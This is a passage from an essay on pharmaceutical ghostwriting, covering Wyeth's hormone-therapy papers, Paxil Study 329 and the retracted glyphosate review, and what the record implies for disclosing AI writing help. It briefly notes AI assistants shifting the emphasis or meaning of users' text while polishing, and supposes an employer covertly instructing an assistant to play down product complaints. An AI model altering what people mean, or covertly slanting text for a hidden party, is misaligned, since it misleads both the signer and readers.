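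Wyeth first decided what the papers should say. Its marketing department held monthly meetings about publication strategy, and in 2002 managers asked for at least one positive study a month. Notes from a meeting in 2000 show that planners had chosen an argument for one paper, which would question whether progestins (one of the two types of hormone in Prempro) cause breast cancer, and suggested a doctor, John Eden, as its author.

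DesignWrite wrote a first draft, sent it to Wyeth and worked Wyeth's comments into a second. The academic who would sign the article then received this company-approved version, and DesignWrite added any comments from the academic to a third draft. In 1997 DesignWrite was due to write 20 review articles at $20,000 each, and the price later rose to $25,000. Four reports on a trial of low-dose Prempro also cost $25,000 each. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing the articles.

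Some academics approved what they received, but others insisted on changes. Sandra Leiblum, who was to co-sign a review on menopause and sexuality, asked whether she would be more of an "editor" than the main writer. DesignWrite had told her "we become your postdocs" and promised complete editorial control. She found many factual errors in the material and thought it overemphasized hormones compared with relationships. She refused to be an author until DesignWrite had made the many changes she wanted. Another academic tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author but failed.

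The company generally accepted changes that left its message intact. One author wanted to shorten a paper on early bone loss and aim it at practising doctors. Participants at a strategy meeting agreed, as long as the paper still said that hormone therapy was the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss in women entering menopause. When another author sent a manuscript to a journal on his own initiative, DesignWrite gave him an updated draft, and he agreed to try to include its revisions.

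An author's corrections could also be lost if Wyeth reused the paper. A Wyeth employee who was asked about reusing commissioned papers advised giving new authors the ghostwriter's version, without the previous author's changes, because Wyeth owned that draft.

DesignWrite's writers also answered the journals' peer reviewers. When one reviewer wanted a change to a statement that there was no definitive causal link between estrogen treatment and breast cancer, the ghostwriter replied that the change was "not justified". By its own count, the firm produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products between 1997 and 2003. McHenry's *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (2010) says the released documents revealed ghostwriting in 18 medical journals.

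### From planned message to published sentence

Because Fugh-Berman had the plans as well as the papers, she could compare them:

| Subject | Planned message | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Whether hormone therapy causes breast cancer | Studies "fail to provide definitive evidence of causality" | Any increase in risk "must be small" |
| Whether progestins cause it | "Why progestins may not be responsible" | Studies "have not provided a physiologic foundation to implicate progestin" |
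| Estrogen after breast cancer | It "does not appear to increase risk of recurrence" | It "does not negatively affect breast cancer recurrence or survival" |
| Reassuring patients | Connect the therapy to birth control pills, which many women feel comfortable with | It contains "the same hormones found in birth control pills", at lower doses |

In the third row, the published sentence is firmer than the cautious plan, although it attributes the finding to observational studies. Such studies compare women who chose the treatment with women who didn't, so the two groups may also differ in health or income.

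Much of the influence came from choosing which studies to emphasize. In 1998, a randomized trial found that hormone therapy did not prevent heart attacks or similar events in women with heart disease. A ghostwritten article from 2000 acknowledged that randomized trials had not confirmed a protective effect, but told doctors that the "remarkable consistency" of observational studies supported one. In 2002, a large randomized trial in healthy women showed that the therapy did not prevent cardiovascular disease and increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke.

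Wyeth changed its messages when its commercial interests changed. The company first wanted papers to raise doubts about raloxifene, a competing drug for osteoporosis, and a 1999 article questioned the balance of risks and benefits for raloxifene's whole class of drugs. But Wyeth was developing its own drug in that class, so it decided to suggest that future drugs in the class might be better. A 2001 article under the same author's name says doctors "eagerly anticipated" the next generation.

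Most of the quotations about breast cancer come from a journal supplement that Wyeth funded in 2001. Wyeth paid about $413,000 for the supplement, the meeting that led to it and its accreditation as training for doctors. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, at a little over $3 each. It disclosed an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, so readers could not tell who had written the drafts or chosen the topics.

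A match between a plan and a paper doesn't prove that the academic would have written something else without the company's involvement. Many doctors sincerely believed in hormone therapy, and Wyeth could look for authors who already agreed. The documents are stronger evidence about the process, because they show marketing staff choosing conclusions and a firm defending them against reviewers, without readers knowing. Even after all her corrections, Leiblum's review says that continual estrogen loss may contribute to lower self-esteem and diminished desire, which fits the planned message about quality of life.

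### Sertraline and rofecoxib

One firm could manage a large part of what doctors read about a drug. The editorial *Increasing the trust in scientific authorship* (2003) introduces a study by David Healy and Dinah Cattell of articles about Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft). They used a list of 85 articles that the New York agency Current Medical Directions had prepared for Pfizer in 1999. Some of the articles had a first draft, but their authors' names were still "to be determined".

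Healy and Cattell compared 55 published articles from the agency's list with 41 others on treatment with sertraline. The 55 included 25 clinical trials, all with results favourable to Pfizer. Of the 41 others, 18 were positive, 20 negative and three ambiguous. This contrast is less damning than it looks, because 16 of the 41 were letters and most of the negative articles described side effects. Doctors often write to journals when a drug has harmed someone, but rarely when it has worked as expected.

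The omitted harms are better evidence. Six articles in the series concerned children and adolescents. Together they mentioned one suicidal act, though there had been six among the patients they drew on, plus three other cases of suicidality. Four of the six acts occurred among 44 patients with depression, a rate of 9%. An article on sertraline for depression in young people reported only side effects that affected more than 10% of patients, so it left out suicidal acts without any false statement.

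Articles in the series published in 1998 were also cited more often, averaging 20.2 citations compared with 7.7 for the other articles once letters were excluded. Only two of the 55 articles in the series acknowledged writing help from someone who was not listed as an author. But the list does not show which data the academics had seen, so some may have contributed much more than others.

Joseph Ross and colleagues used court records to study ghostwriting and guest authorship in articles about rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, and published their findings in JAMA in 2008. A critic writing in The Rheumatologist searched the same records and confirmed that they contained clear examples of ghostwriting and inappropriate ordering of authors. But the critic also looked up some of the rheumatologists whose articles the study had implicated. For one of them, the only document was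 a grant request to another company, in which an unrelated person cited an article by that rheumatologist. Being on the study's list was therefore not proof of ghostwriting in every case.

### The Paxil trial known as Study 329

In 2001 a psychiatric journal published a trial by Martin Keller and 21 co-authors, which concluded that the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) was safe and effective for teenagers. Documents from a later lawsuit showed that a communications agency had written the first draft, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides* (2026). Keller and the agency's writer contradicted each other about this under oath, and the authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten.

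In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial from the manufacturer's records, following the protocol the company wrote before it saw any results. The 275 participants had taken a placebo, paroxetine or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The protocol treated a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful, so the 1.6-point gap was too small to matter much even if it was real. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

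The 2001 paper reached a favourable conclusion partly by reporting different outcomes. The protocol named eight, but the company's internal report tested 28. Each involved comparing two drugs with placebo, which makes 56 tests on one version of the data. If neither drug did anything, the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce an average of

56 × 0.05 = 2.8

significant differences in one direction or the other. Four outcomes that were not in the protocol were the only ones the paper reported as significant. The company's report says that they belonged to an analysis plan from about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked the manufacturer, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for evidence of this plan and never received any.

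The reanalysis also found more harm with paroxetine than the original paper had suggested, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the team obtained the original case forms for 34% of the participants and found events it judged to be suicidality filed under labels such as "mood lability". A doctor reading the published article could not have discovered this. An independent writer given the same tables might not have either, because the outcomes and labels were chosen before the article was written.

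GSK told the team that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors. The Brown Daily Herald reported in *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015) that Keller also stood by the original conclusions. In 2012, GSK had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, as well as allegations that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article.

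The journal attached no warning to the paper until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern, a notice that tells readers an article is under review. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer had sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. In Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), a senior editor at The BMJ complained that the notice didn't explain what the concerns were. By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times.

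A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good under the law he relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The ruling did not assess the clinical trial. When the report appeared in April 2026, the journal was still reviewing the paper and had not retracted it.

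### The glyphosate review

The same practice occurred in toxicology. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, pose no health risk to people at typical exposure levels. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new review by having the company write sections that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way, according to California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe*.

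The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in late 2025. According to Nestle (2026), it did so partly because the editors could not tell which parts Monsanto employees had written or how much the company had influenced the conclusions, and because the authors may have received undisclosed payments. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes two more objections from the retraction notice, that the review based its conclusions solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and that it left out several other long-term studies of toxicity and cancer available at the time.

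These are reasons to distrust the review, but they do not show that glyphosate is dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency said its next glyphosate assessment would not rely on the retracted article, and that it had considered more than 6,000 studies, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (July 2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called for the journal to reverse the retraction.

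### How common it was

All five cases became known largely because people sued the companies. In the Wyeth litigation, even that was not enough to make the documents public until the journal *PLoS Medicine* and The New York Times persuaded the court to unseal them. Lawyers mostly sue over products that seem to have harmed someone, so these cases can't show how common ghostwriting was for other products. Researchers have tried to estimate that in other ways:

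| Estimate | What the researchers counted | Where they looked |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Trials in which someone who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the paper went unnamed | 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994–1995 |
| 18–40% | Articles managed by communication companies that Pfizer had hired | Articles about sertraline |
| 11% | Articles with a ghost author, according to a survey of authors | Six medical journals in 1996 |

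The 75% figure comes from *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007), which compared trial protocols with the published papers. The study did not count anyone thanked in the acknowledgments as a ghost author. But it counted a trial as ghost-authored if a single statistician went unnamed, even if the academics had written every word, so the figure is not the share of papers that companies secretly wrote. The middle estimate has a similar limit, because an agency can manage an article without writing all of it.

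The survey covered all kinds of articles, many unrelated to drug companies, and it relied on authors to disclose any ghost authors. Its result could be compatible with the Danish one even if everyone answered honestly. If 15% of the articles in a journal reported company trials, 75% of those had ghost authors, and no other articles did, the overall rate would be about 11%.

Survey results also differ. *Ghostwriters in the scientific world* cites six surveys in which possible ghostwriting ranged from 0.9% to 24.1%. Guest authors, also called honorary authors, seem to be more common than ghosts. *Transgression in scientific communication* reports that in the 1996 survey, 19% of articles had guest authors and 2% had both guests and ghosts. About 28% therefore had at least one or the other. Guest authorship often involves no company, since a junior researcher may add the head of the department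 as an author.

Estimates of guest authorship also depend on how researchers ask about it. In *Honorary authorship in high-impact journals in anaesthesia and pain medicine*, Matawlie, Arjun Sharma and colleagues (2021) measured it both by asking corresponding authors for their opinion and by checking contributions against formal authorship guidelines. Only 22% of the people they contacted replied, and authors with something to hide may be less likely to answer.

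*A portrait of commissioned literature*, published in 2026, says that existing estimates of how much medical ghostwriting there is are old, and that a hard number is difficult, if not impossible, to give because the industry is opaque.

### The case for professional writers

A researcher who is good at running trials may write slowly or badly, and a professional writer can produce a clear paper from results that might otherwise never be published. Healy and Cattell accepted much of this argument despite their findings about sertraline. They thought agencies probably improved the writing and made at least some results more likely to be published. They also expected some agencies to take journals' disclosure requirements more seriously than many academics do.

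Their evidence on reporting was a study in which company-sponsored trials reported side effects more fully than government-sponsored or independent ones. This supports the defence only indirectly, because company trials also differ in how closely they are monitored, so the study doesn't show that the writers made the difference. The editorial published with their paper noted how little research had been done on how professional writers affect medical literature.

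The argument is also about the writing help itself, whether or not it was hidden. DesignWrite offered a service closer to ordinary editing, charging $10,000 for a manuscript that the author or another agency had written. If the academics have analysed the data and reached their own conclusions, a named writer can help readers understand those conclusions. In much of the Wyeth work, the company had chosen the message before the academic saw a draft, so clearer prose would mainly have made that message more persuasive.

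Healy and Cattell proposed that companies release the raw data from their trials, so that other researchers could check a paper no matter who had written it. Something close to this happened with Study 329, although it took until 2015. After negotiations, GSK gave Le Noury and colleagues access to about 77,000 pages of anonymized case forms.

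## Did disclosure rules stop ghostwriting, and which lessons apply to AI?

Disclosure rules seem to have made papers more likely to name professional writers. They did not stop companies from planning and drafting papers for academics to sign, and hardly any academics are known to have been penalized for signing one. The main differences with AI help are that most people ask for it themselves and that usually nobody is using the text to sell a product. But a vague disclosure can mislead readers in both cases.

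### What the rules require

The main authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose recommendations nearly 2,000 journals had adopted by 2016. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
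2. They drafted the text or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to answer for the whole work if anyone questions its accuracy or integrity.

Anyone who meets fewer than four of the criteria belongs in the acknowledgments, with a description of what they did. Writing assistance alone does not make someone an author. The committee also strongly encourages journals to publish statements listing each person's contributions.

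Companies have their own guidance, called Good Publication Practice. The International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP) lists versions from 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2022 on its page *GPP 2022 Guidelines*. The latest, *Good Publication Practice (GPP) Guidelines for Company-Sponsored Biomedical Research* (2022), covers how companies plan, develop, review and approve publications, work that mostly happens before submission to a journal. It defines a medical writer as someone who "supports the work of individual publications", as quoted in *A portrait of commissioned literature*.

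| Rule | What it can show | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship criteria | Who takes responsibility for the paper | Who wrote it, since reviewing a draft is enough |
| Contributor statement | Which tasks each named person did | Who proposed the paper, and which product it supports |
| Acknowledgment | That a writer helped, and often who paid | Whether "help" meant writing the first draft |
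| Good Publication Practice | How a company should plan and approve papers | Whether it did so for a particular paper |

### Did fewer papers have ghosts?

The best evidence of improvement comes from a repeat of the 1996 survey of authors. In *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011) heard from 630 authors of articles published in 2008. Ghost authors had contributed to 7.9% of the articles, down from 11.5% in 1996, a fall that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.023). But some of the fall may reflect the choice of journals. The 1996 survey included three smaller journals, while the later one covered six of the most cited, including *PLoS Medicine*, which did not exist in 1996.

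Guest authorship fell only slightly, from 19.3% to 17.6%, although the criteria should exclude guests. In original research articles, it rose from 16.3% to 25%, according to Times Higher Education's *Phantom and parasitical menaces*.

Journals that required contributor statements did no better at preventing ghostwriting than those that didn't, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011). This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only six journals, and the journals with the worst problems may have been the first to require the statements.

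Professional writers reported a larger improvement. In surveys of two medical writers' associations, the share of respondents' contributions that went unacknowledged fell from 62% in 2005 to 42% in 2008. (The Scholarly Kitchen at first misreported these figures as the share of papers with ghostwriters.) But this share falls whenever companies start naming their writers, even if those writers do the same work as before.

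More recent data suggest that many papers still don't name the firms involved. *A portrait of commissioned literature* examined 4,784 papers listed on medical communication firms' websites or in company lists released through lawsuits. Only 18% acknowledged such a firm and 33.6% named one in the byline, so at least 48% did neither. Not all the papers in that 48% were ghostwritten, since a firm may have supplied only an analysis, and some papers may thank a writer by name without naming the employer.

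### "Editorial assistance"

Alastair Matheson, who worked as a medical writer for 15 years, argues that companies can follow the authorship rules and still hide their role. Suppose a company designs a trial, analyses the data and has a writer draft the paper. An academic who suggests a change to the design, comments on the draft and approves the final version qualifies as an author. If the company leaves final approval to the academic, its staff do not qualify, however much of the work they did. Matheson (2011), in *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship*, called the three criteria then in force a "triple lock" that companies had turned to their advantage.

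The committee later added the fourth criterion, on accountability. It also said that anyone who meets the first should have the opportunity to meet the rest. Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, replied that company staff don't have to take that opportunity and may prefer not to. He also objected that no named author has to write anything, because revising a draft is enough. The current wording says "reviewing" where the version he quoted said "revising", so an academic could now qualify without changing the draft.

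The article on Study 329, the Paxil trial in teenagers, shows how little an acknowledgment can reveal. A communications agency's writer produced a first draft, which came to light in a lawsuit. The article credits the writer with "editorial assistance" at the end of a block of small print, as Matheson noted in a 2016 BMJ article excerpted by the blog Pharmacoserias (2016). Because of that credit, the paper was not ghostwritten under the writing trade's definition.

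Matheson complains more broadly that the rules create a record without informing readers. Someone who searches the small print may find the writer's name, but most readers see a list of academics at the top. Contributor lists also have gaps. CRediT, a widely discussed scheme, offers 14 kinds of contribution, but in 2016 it had none for proposing the paper, owning the data or marketing the product. The ICMJE requires only authors to declare their interests, so a writer left out of the byline needn't declare any.

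The US Senate Finance Committee's *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature* (2010), a report by Senator Charles Grassley's staff, also found that companies' role remained "veiled or undisclosed" despite acknowledgments of editorial assistance. Grassley asked journals, medical centres and the National Institutes of Health for stricter rules (Tanne, 2010, *US senator calls for tougher rules on ghostwriting*).

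### The writers' reply

Medical writers' associations rejected Matheson's account. Writing for the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP), Weigel (2016) replied in *Medical literature has seen a positive evolution of transparency* that the field had become more open and had not merely renamed ghostwriting. The Global Alliance of Publication Professionals (GAPP) added that a writer named in the paper is not a ghostwriter.

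GAPP also disputed Matheson's reading of the rules, according to The Publication Plan's *Defining ghostwriting* (2016). GAPP pointed out that a writer who meets all the criteria can be an author, that journals decide where to print acknowledgments, and that evidence suggests companies mostly don't dictate what writers say. Another reply, *Re: A ghostwriter by any other name*, said Matheson had ignored the main reason people use writers, lack of time, and that organizations other than drug companies use them too.

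GAPP is right that the criteria don't ban writers, but someone hired only to write the paper will usually fail the first criterion. The point about small print is fair to the writers, though it doesn't explain why someone who wrote the first draft should be credited with "editorial assistance". Both sides have a stake in this, since the associations represent people who do this work and Matheson relies heavily on his own experience of it.

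The dispute is also about what writing is. In a 1995 exchange in JAMA that Matheson quotes, DeBakey and DeBakey argued that writing a paper is part of thinking it through, and can expose a vague thesis or a faulty analysis. Two of the journal's editors, Flanagin and Rennie, saw writing help as a service that many scientists need and that papers should simply disclose. The ICMJE rules reflect the editors' view. The experiments with inline suggestions favour the DeBakeys' view, because people who accepted help with their sentences also changed which topics they covered.

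The journal *Neurology* has a stricter rule, which requires anyone who wrote the first draft or answered the peer reviewers to be listed as an author, with full disclosure. Matheson wants to go further and put the company in the byline, with the name of the drug below it. Readers would easily notice either change.

### Few policies and fewer penalties

Universities could have punished academics for signing papers they didn't write, but most had no published rule against it. Lacasse and Leo (2010), in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, searched for the policies of 50 leading centres. Ten banned ghostwriting explicitly and three more banned it in effect, while 26 had no published policy on ghostwriting or authorship. Some may have had unpublished rules.

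Duke University's policy required authors to have contributed substantially, but it did not require a paper to list everyone who had. An academic could therefore do enough work to qualify as an author and still leave out the company's writer. Lacasse and Leo proposed treating such omissions as research misconduct, on a par with plagiarism. They knew of no public case in which an administrator had penalised anyone for ghostwriting.

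A year later, Stern and Lemmens (2011), in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, also found no public sanctions by universities. They suggested that it can be hard to establish what an academic did, that the people involved are often successful and powerful, and that punishing them might draw attention to ordinary guest authorship. The last worry is realistic, since a survey of social scientists, *And the credit goes to …*, found that about 43% of papers had at least one guest author by the ICMJE criteria, compared with 3.4% that had a ghost author. Journals also have a financial reason to avoid punishing ghostwriting, because they sell reprints of articles to companies.

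Journals also rarely correct the literature. Of the 229 papers from company lists in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, journals had retracted none and issued no expressions of concern. Being on a list doesn't make a paper wrong, so some may not need correcting. But the companies included Purdue, Mallinckrodt and Philip Morris, all of which have promoted misleading information about their products in scientific publications.

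### Could guest authors be liable for fraud?

Since universities and journals weren't acting, Stern and Lemmens proposed using the courts. Many journals make authors sign a form confirming that they meet the criteria for authorship. A guest author who signs it knowingly makes a false statement to gain something valuable, a publication, and harms readers who pay for genuine articles. Stern and Lemmens argue that this is fraud, and that two such articles for the same product could fall under RICO, a US racketeering law that lets victims claim triple damages.

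They give an example of how to measure the harm. If a subscription costs $100 a year and the journal publishes 100 articles, each fraudulent article costs a subscriber $1, or $3 after tripling. With 20,000 subscribers, the total would be $60,000 per article.

Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry (2012), in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, endorsed the theory but doubted that any law firm would take on such a difficult case for so little money. They suggested adding guest authors as defendants to injured patients' existing suits against manufacturers. An academic who vouches for a drug's safety should know that patients may be hurt if the information is false, and the claim does not require the patient's doctor to have read the article if colleagues passed on its message. Lawyers had begun adding ghostwriting firms to such suits, but Bosch and colleagues knew of none that named a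 guest author.

In 2004 Pfizer paid $430 million to settle a case over the marketing of Neurontin. The case included allegations of paying doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. The *PLoS Medicine* editors saw no evidence that ghostwriting had declined, and wrote in *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) that the legal proposals therefore deserved serious consideration.

However, a fraud claim requires a false statement. An academic who barely glanced at the paper would make one by signing the form, but the academic Matheson describes commented on the design and the draft, and so could sign truthfully. The proposal would therefore deter the crudest guest authorship but not the arrangement that worries Matheson most.

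Stern and Lemmens also suggest penalising companies that cite such articles in court, which has a precedent. In 1926 employees of Hartford, a glass company, wrote an article praising its moulding method and got a union president, William Clarke, to sign it. Hartford used the article to win a patent and again in a lawsuit against a competitor, where the appeals court quoted it in ruling for Hartford. The ghostwriting came out years later, when a separate case forced Hartford to disclose its files. Hartford argued that the article was accurate, but in 1944 the US Supreme Court replied that "truth needs no disguise" and threw out both the earlier judgment and the patent.

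### How AI help compares

What the Court objected to was a company's argument presented as an independent opinion. Most AI help involves nothing of the kind, as a comparison with the Wyeth papers and similar cases makes clear:

| | Ghostwriting for a company | Typical AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the message? | The company, often before it has found an author | The writer, although the model may shift it |
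| Who has an interest in the message? | The company, which sells the product | Mainly the writer |
| Who drafts first? | A paid writer | The writer when polishing, the model when drafting from notes, and both with inline suggestions |
| How much does the named author change? | Anything from nothing to extensive corrections | Often nothing |
| Who is accountable? | The academics, while the company may stay out of the byline | The person who signs |
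| What records survive? | Company files, which may emerge in a lawsuit | Drafts and chat histories, if the writer keeps them |

The shopkeeper who asks an assistant to polish her letter chose the subject, the position and the tool. Nobody recruited her to lend credibility to someone else's argument. If the assistant makes her letter firmer, that is usually a side effect of training, and its developer gains nothing from closing Mill Street. She also has no reason to know about the change, whereas an academic who receives a finished paper knows that someone else wrote it. Fraud requires a knowingly false statement, so the fraud theory fits AI help badly.

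Her case is closer to one that Stern and Lemmens set aside as less worrying, in which researchers hire a writer themselves and keep control of the data and the analysis. For such cases, they recommend reporting what the writer did. The ICMJE similarly tells authors to report AI writing help in the acknowledgments, as they would human writing help. It does not let them list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility. *Neurology*'s solution of listing the writer as an author therefore cannot be used for AI.

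Draxler and colleagues draw the comparison more directly in the title of their postcard study, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Like guest authors, many of their participants signed texts they had not written, but no company commissioned the postcards and no patients relied on them.

In one way, useful disclosure is harder for AI help than for ghostwriting. A doctor can guess which way a review of hormone therapy leans after learning that Wyeth paid for it, but a neighbour who knows the shopkeeper used ChatGPT can't tell whether it made her sound more or less committed to closing the street.

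The difference in intent also disappears when someone sets up the assistant to favour a side. An employer could instruct its staff's assistant to play down complaints about a product, and the staff might never see the instruction. That would be closer to Wyeth's planning meetings, except that the people signing the text would know less than Wyeth's authors did. A company could also have a model draft papers for academics to sign, which would be ordinary ghostwriting done more cheaply.

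### What to take from the medical record

"I used AI to improve the wording" is as vague as "editorial assistance", because it could describe a corrected comma or a new argument. It would be more useful to say whether the model corrected the text, rewrote it, or drafted it from notes. The distinction matters to readers. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, their impressions of the writer changed more when AI had drafted the text from notes than when it had polished it. More detail can make an honest disclosure more informative, but it probably won't make people more honest. In the medical surveys, journals with contributor statements had just as many ghost and guest authors as journals without them. Writers should also record the help when they receive it, before they forget which ideas were the model's.

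Naming whoever controls the tool matters most when that person or company has a stake in the text. With an ordinary chatbot, readers learn little from the model's name, partly because different models often lean the same way. They would learn more from knowing who wrote the assistant's standing instructions and what those instructions contain. Researchers could trace the bias in X's "Explain this post" feature because X had published the feature's instructions. Writers usually can't see such instructions, so the duty to disclose them has to fall on the company or employer that sets them. Publishing them online would help researchers but do little for someone reading a letter, so Matheson's complaint about small print applies here too.

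The medical cases are a strong reason to keep drafts. Wyeth's planned messages and the origin of Hartford's article became known because the files had survived and lawsuits forced their release. A person using AI can save their own version before asking for a polish, along with the request and the reply. This doesn't work for inline suggestions unless the software records which words it supplied. Employers or schools that demand drafts can also use them to monitor how people work, and a dishonest writer can fake them. Nobody will subpoena the shopkeeper's drafts, so their main use is to let her check whether the letter still expresses what she meant.

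Final approval is poor evidence of who shaped a text. Bosch and colleagues point out that academics approved papers only after the company had made sure its message was included. Likewise, a writer who sends an AI paragraph unedited may not have noticed what the model changed.

Approval is still a good way to decide who is responsible for a text. The New York judge who fined two lawyers over invented cases did not need to know who had written each sentence, because the lawyers had filed the text and anyone could check that the cases didn't exist. Holding someone to account for a change of emphasis is much harder, because no court or editor can look it up. The shopkeeper is responsible for her letter whether or not she noticed that "I think" was gone, but her signature doesn't show that she holds the firmer opinion.

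## What must writers disclose about AI help today, and do they?

Scientific journals have the most detailed rules on disclosing AI help. Many now require a statement, but researchers have found that few authors include one. Outside science, the European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to make AI text recognizable, but it exempts much of the everyday help that can change a text's meaning.

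### What journals and publishers require

ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January with a new section in its recommendations for medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask at submission whether authors used AI, and authors should explain in both the cover letter and the paper how they used it. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

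The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, has told authors since February 2023 to state which AI tool they used and how (COPE, 2023).

Neither body lets authors list a chatbot as a co-author, because software cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE adds that a chatbot has no legal standing, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. A chatbot would therefore not qualify even if it wrote every sentence of a paper, and the people who sign the paper are responsible for all of it.

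Publishers have turned these principles into more specific rules. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, requires a separate declaration that names the tool, its purpose and the extent of the authors' oversight. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* also requires a declaration. The rules differ on where the statement goes and on whether light editing counts:

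| Who sets the rule | Where the statement on writing help goes | Polishing and grammar |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter and acknowledgments | No exemption stated |
| COPE | Materials and methods, or a similar section | No exemption stated |
| Elsevier | Its own section just before the references | Basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation are exempt |
| Springer Nature | An "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper | Authors should declare AI-assisted copyediting |

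An author who follows one of these rules exactly could put the statement in the wrong place under another. Readers looking for a disclosure of AI help may have to check three parts of a paper.

Elsevier also supplies a template statement. Authors fill in the tool and the reason, and the rest is prewritten, including an assurance that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed". Authors can therefore publish the same assurance regardless of how carefully they checked the text. It makes clear who is responsible, but it's weak evidence that anyone compared the AI's version with the original.

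### The exemption for copyediting

Until sometime in 2026, Springer Nature didn't ask authors to declare copyediting by AI. Its guidance in March, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, defined this as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting errors of grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The edits could include changes of wording, but not "generative editorial work". By November, the publisher was asking authors to declare AI copyediting.

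The old definition was based on the assumption that a model can change wording and tone without changing what a text claims. The evidence on polishing doesn't support that, as the loss of the shopkeeper's "I think" illustrates. Models change much less when asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, so exempting those requests from disclosure is much easier to defend than exempting polishing.

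Elsevier exempts basic checks but requires authors to disclose when a tool "makes substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". Basing the rule on what the tool did is better than basing it on what the author asked for, because models often do more than they were asked.

But an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its structure, as the grammar edit did when it reversed a student's reason in the essay on self-driving cars. An author could read Elsevier's policy carefully and conclude that there was nothing to declare. In August, *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) explained the policy and added changes of "content" to the list, which would cover this case if the author noticed the change.

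Springer Nature's new guidance sorts AI uses by risk. The publisher rates using a model to "polish or refine the language" as green, the lowest level, for uses that don't influence scholarly judgement. It rates "extensive copy editing or writing support" as amber, for uses that may affect interpretation, framing or emphasis. It doesn't specify how much editing is extensive, and an author who asks a model to polish a paragraph can't know in advance whether the edits will be light or extensive.

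Other publishers and editors have different rules. In its *AI policy*, John Benjamins tells authors to declare any editing or rewriting by generative AI and warns that it can change a text's meaning and voice. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) is more permissive. In its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), it lets editors treat such help like a spelling checker. EASE also points out that editors may struggle to tell a text that AI drafted and a person edited from one that a person drafted and AI edited. That makes any rule that treats the two differently hard to enforce.

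Requiring everyone to declare copyediting also has a drawback. If nearly every paper carries the same line about language editing, readers will learn to skip it, even in the few papers where the editing changed a conclusion.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output in a way that software can detect. It also requires organizations that use AI to generate or alter text to tell readers so, if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties, but lawmakers later agreed to give companies more time to mark the output of systems already on the market.

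The marking duty has its own copyediting exemption. The duty doesn't apply where a system assists with standard editing, or where it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its "semantics", meaning what the text says. Because meeting either condition is enough, it is not entirely clear whether the exemption covers an edit that is standard in form but changes the meaning. The exemption is also hard for providers to apply, since the same model may fix a comma in one letter and reverse an argument in the next.

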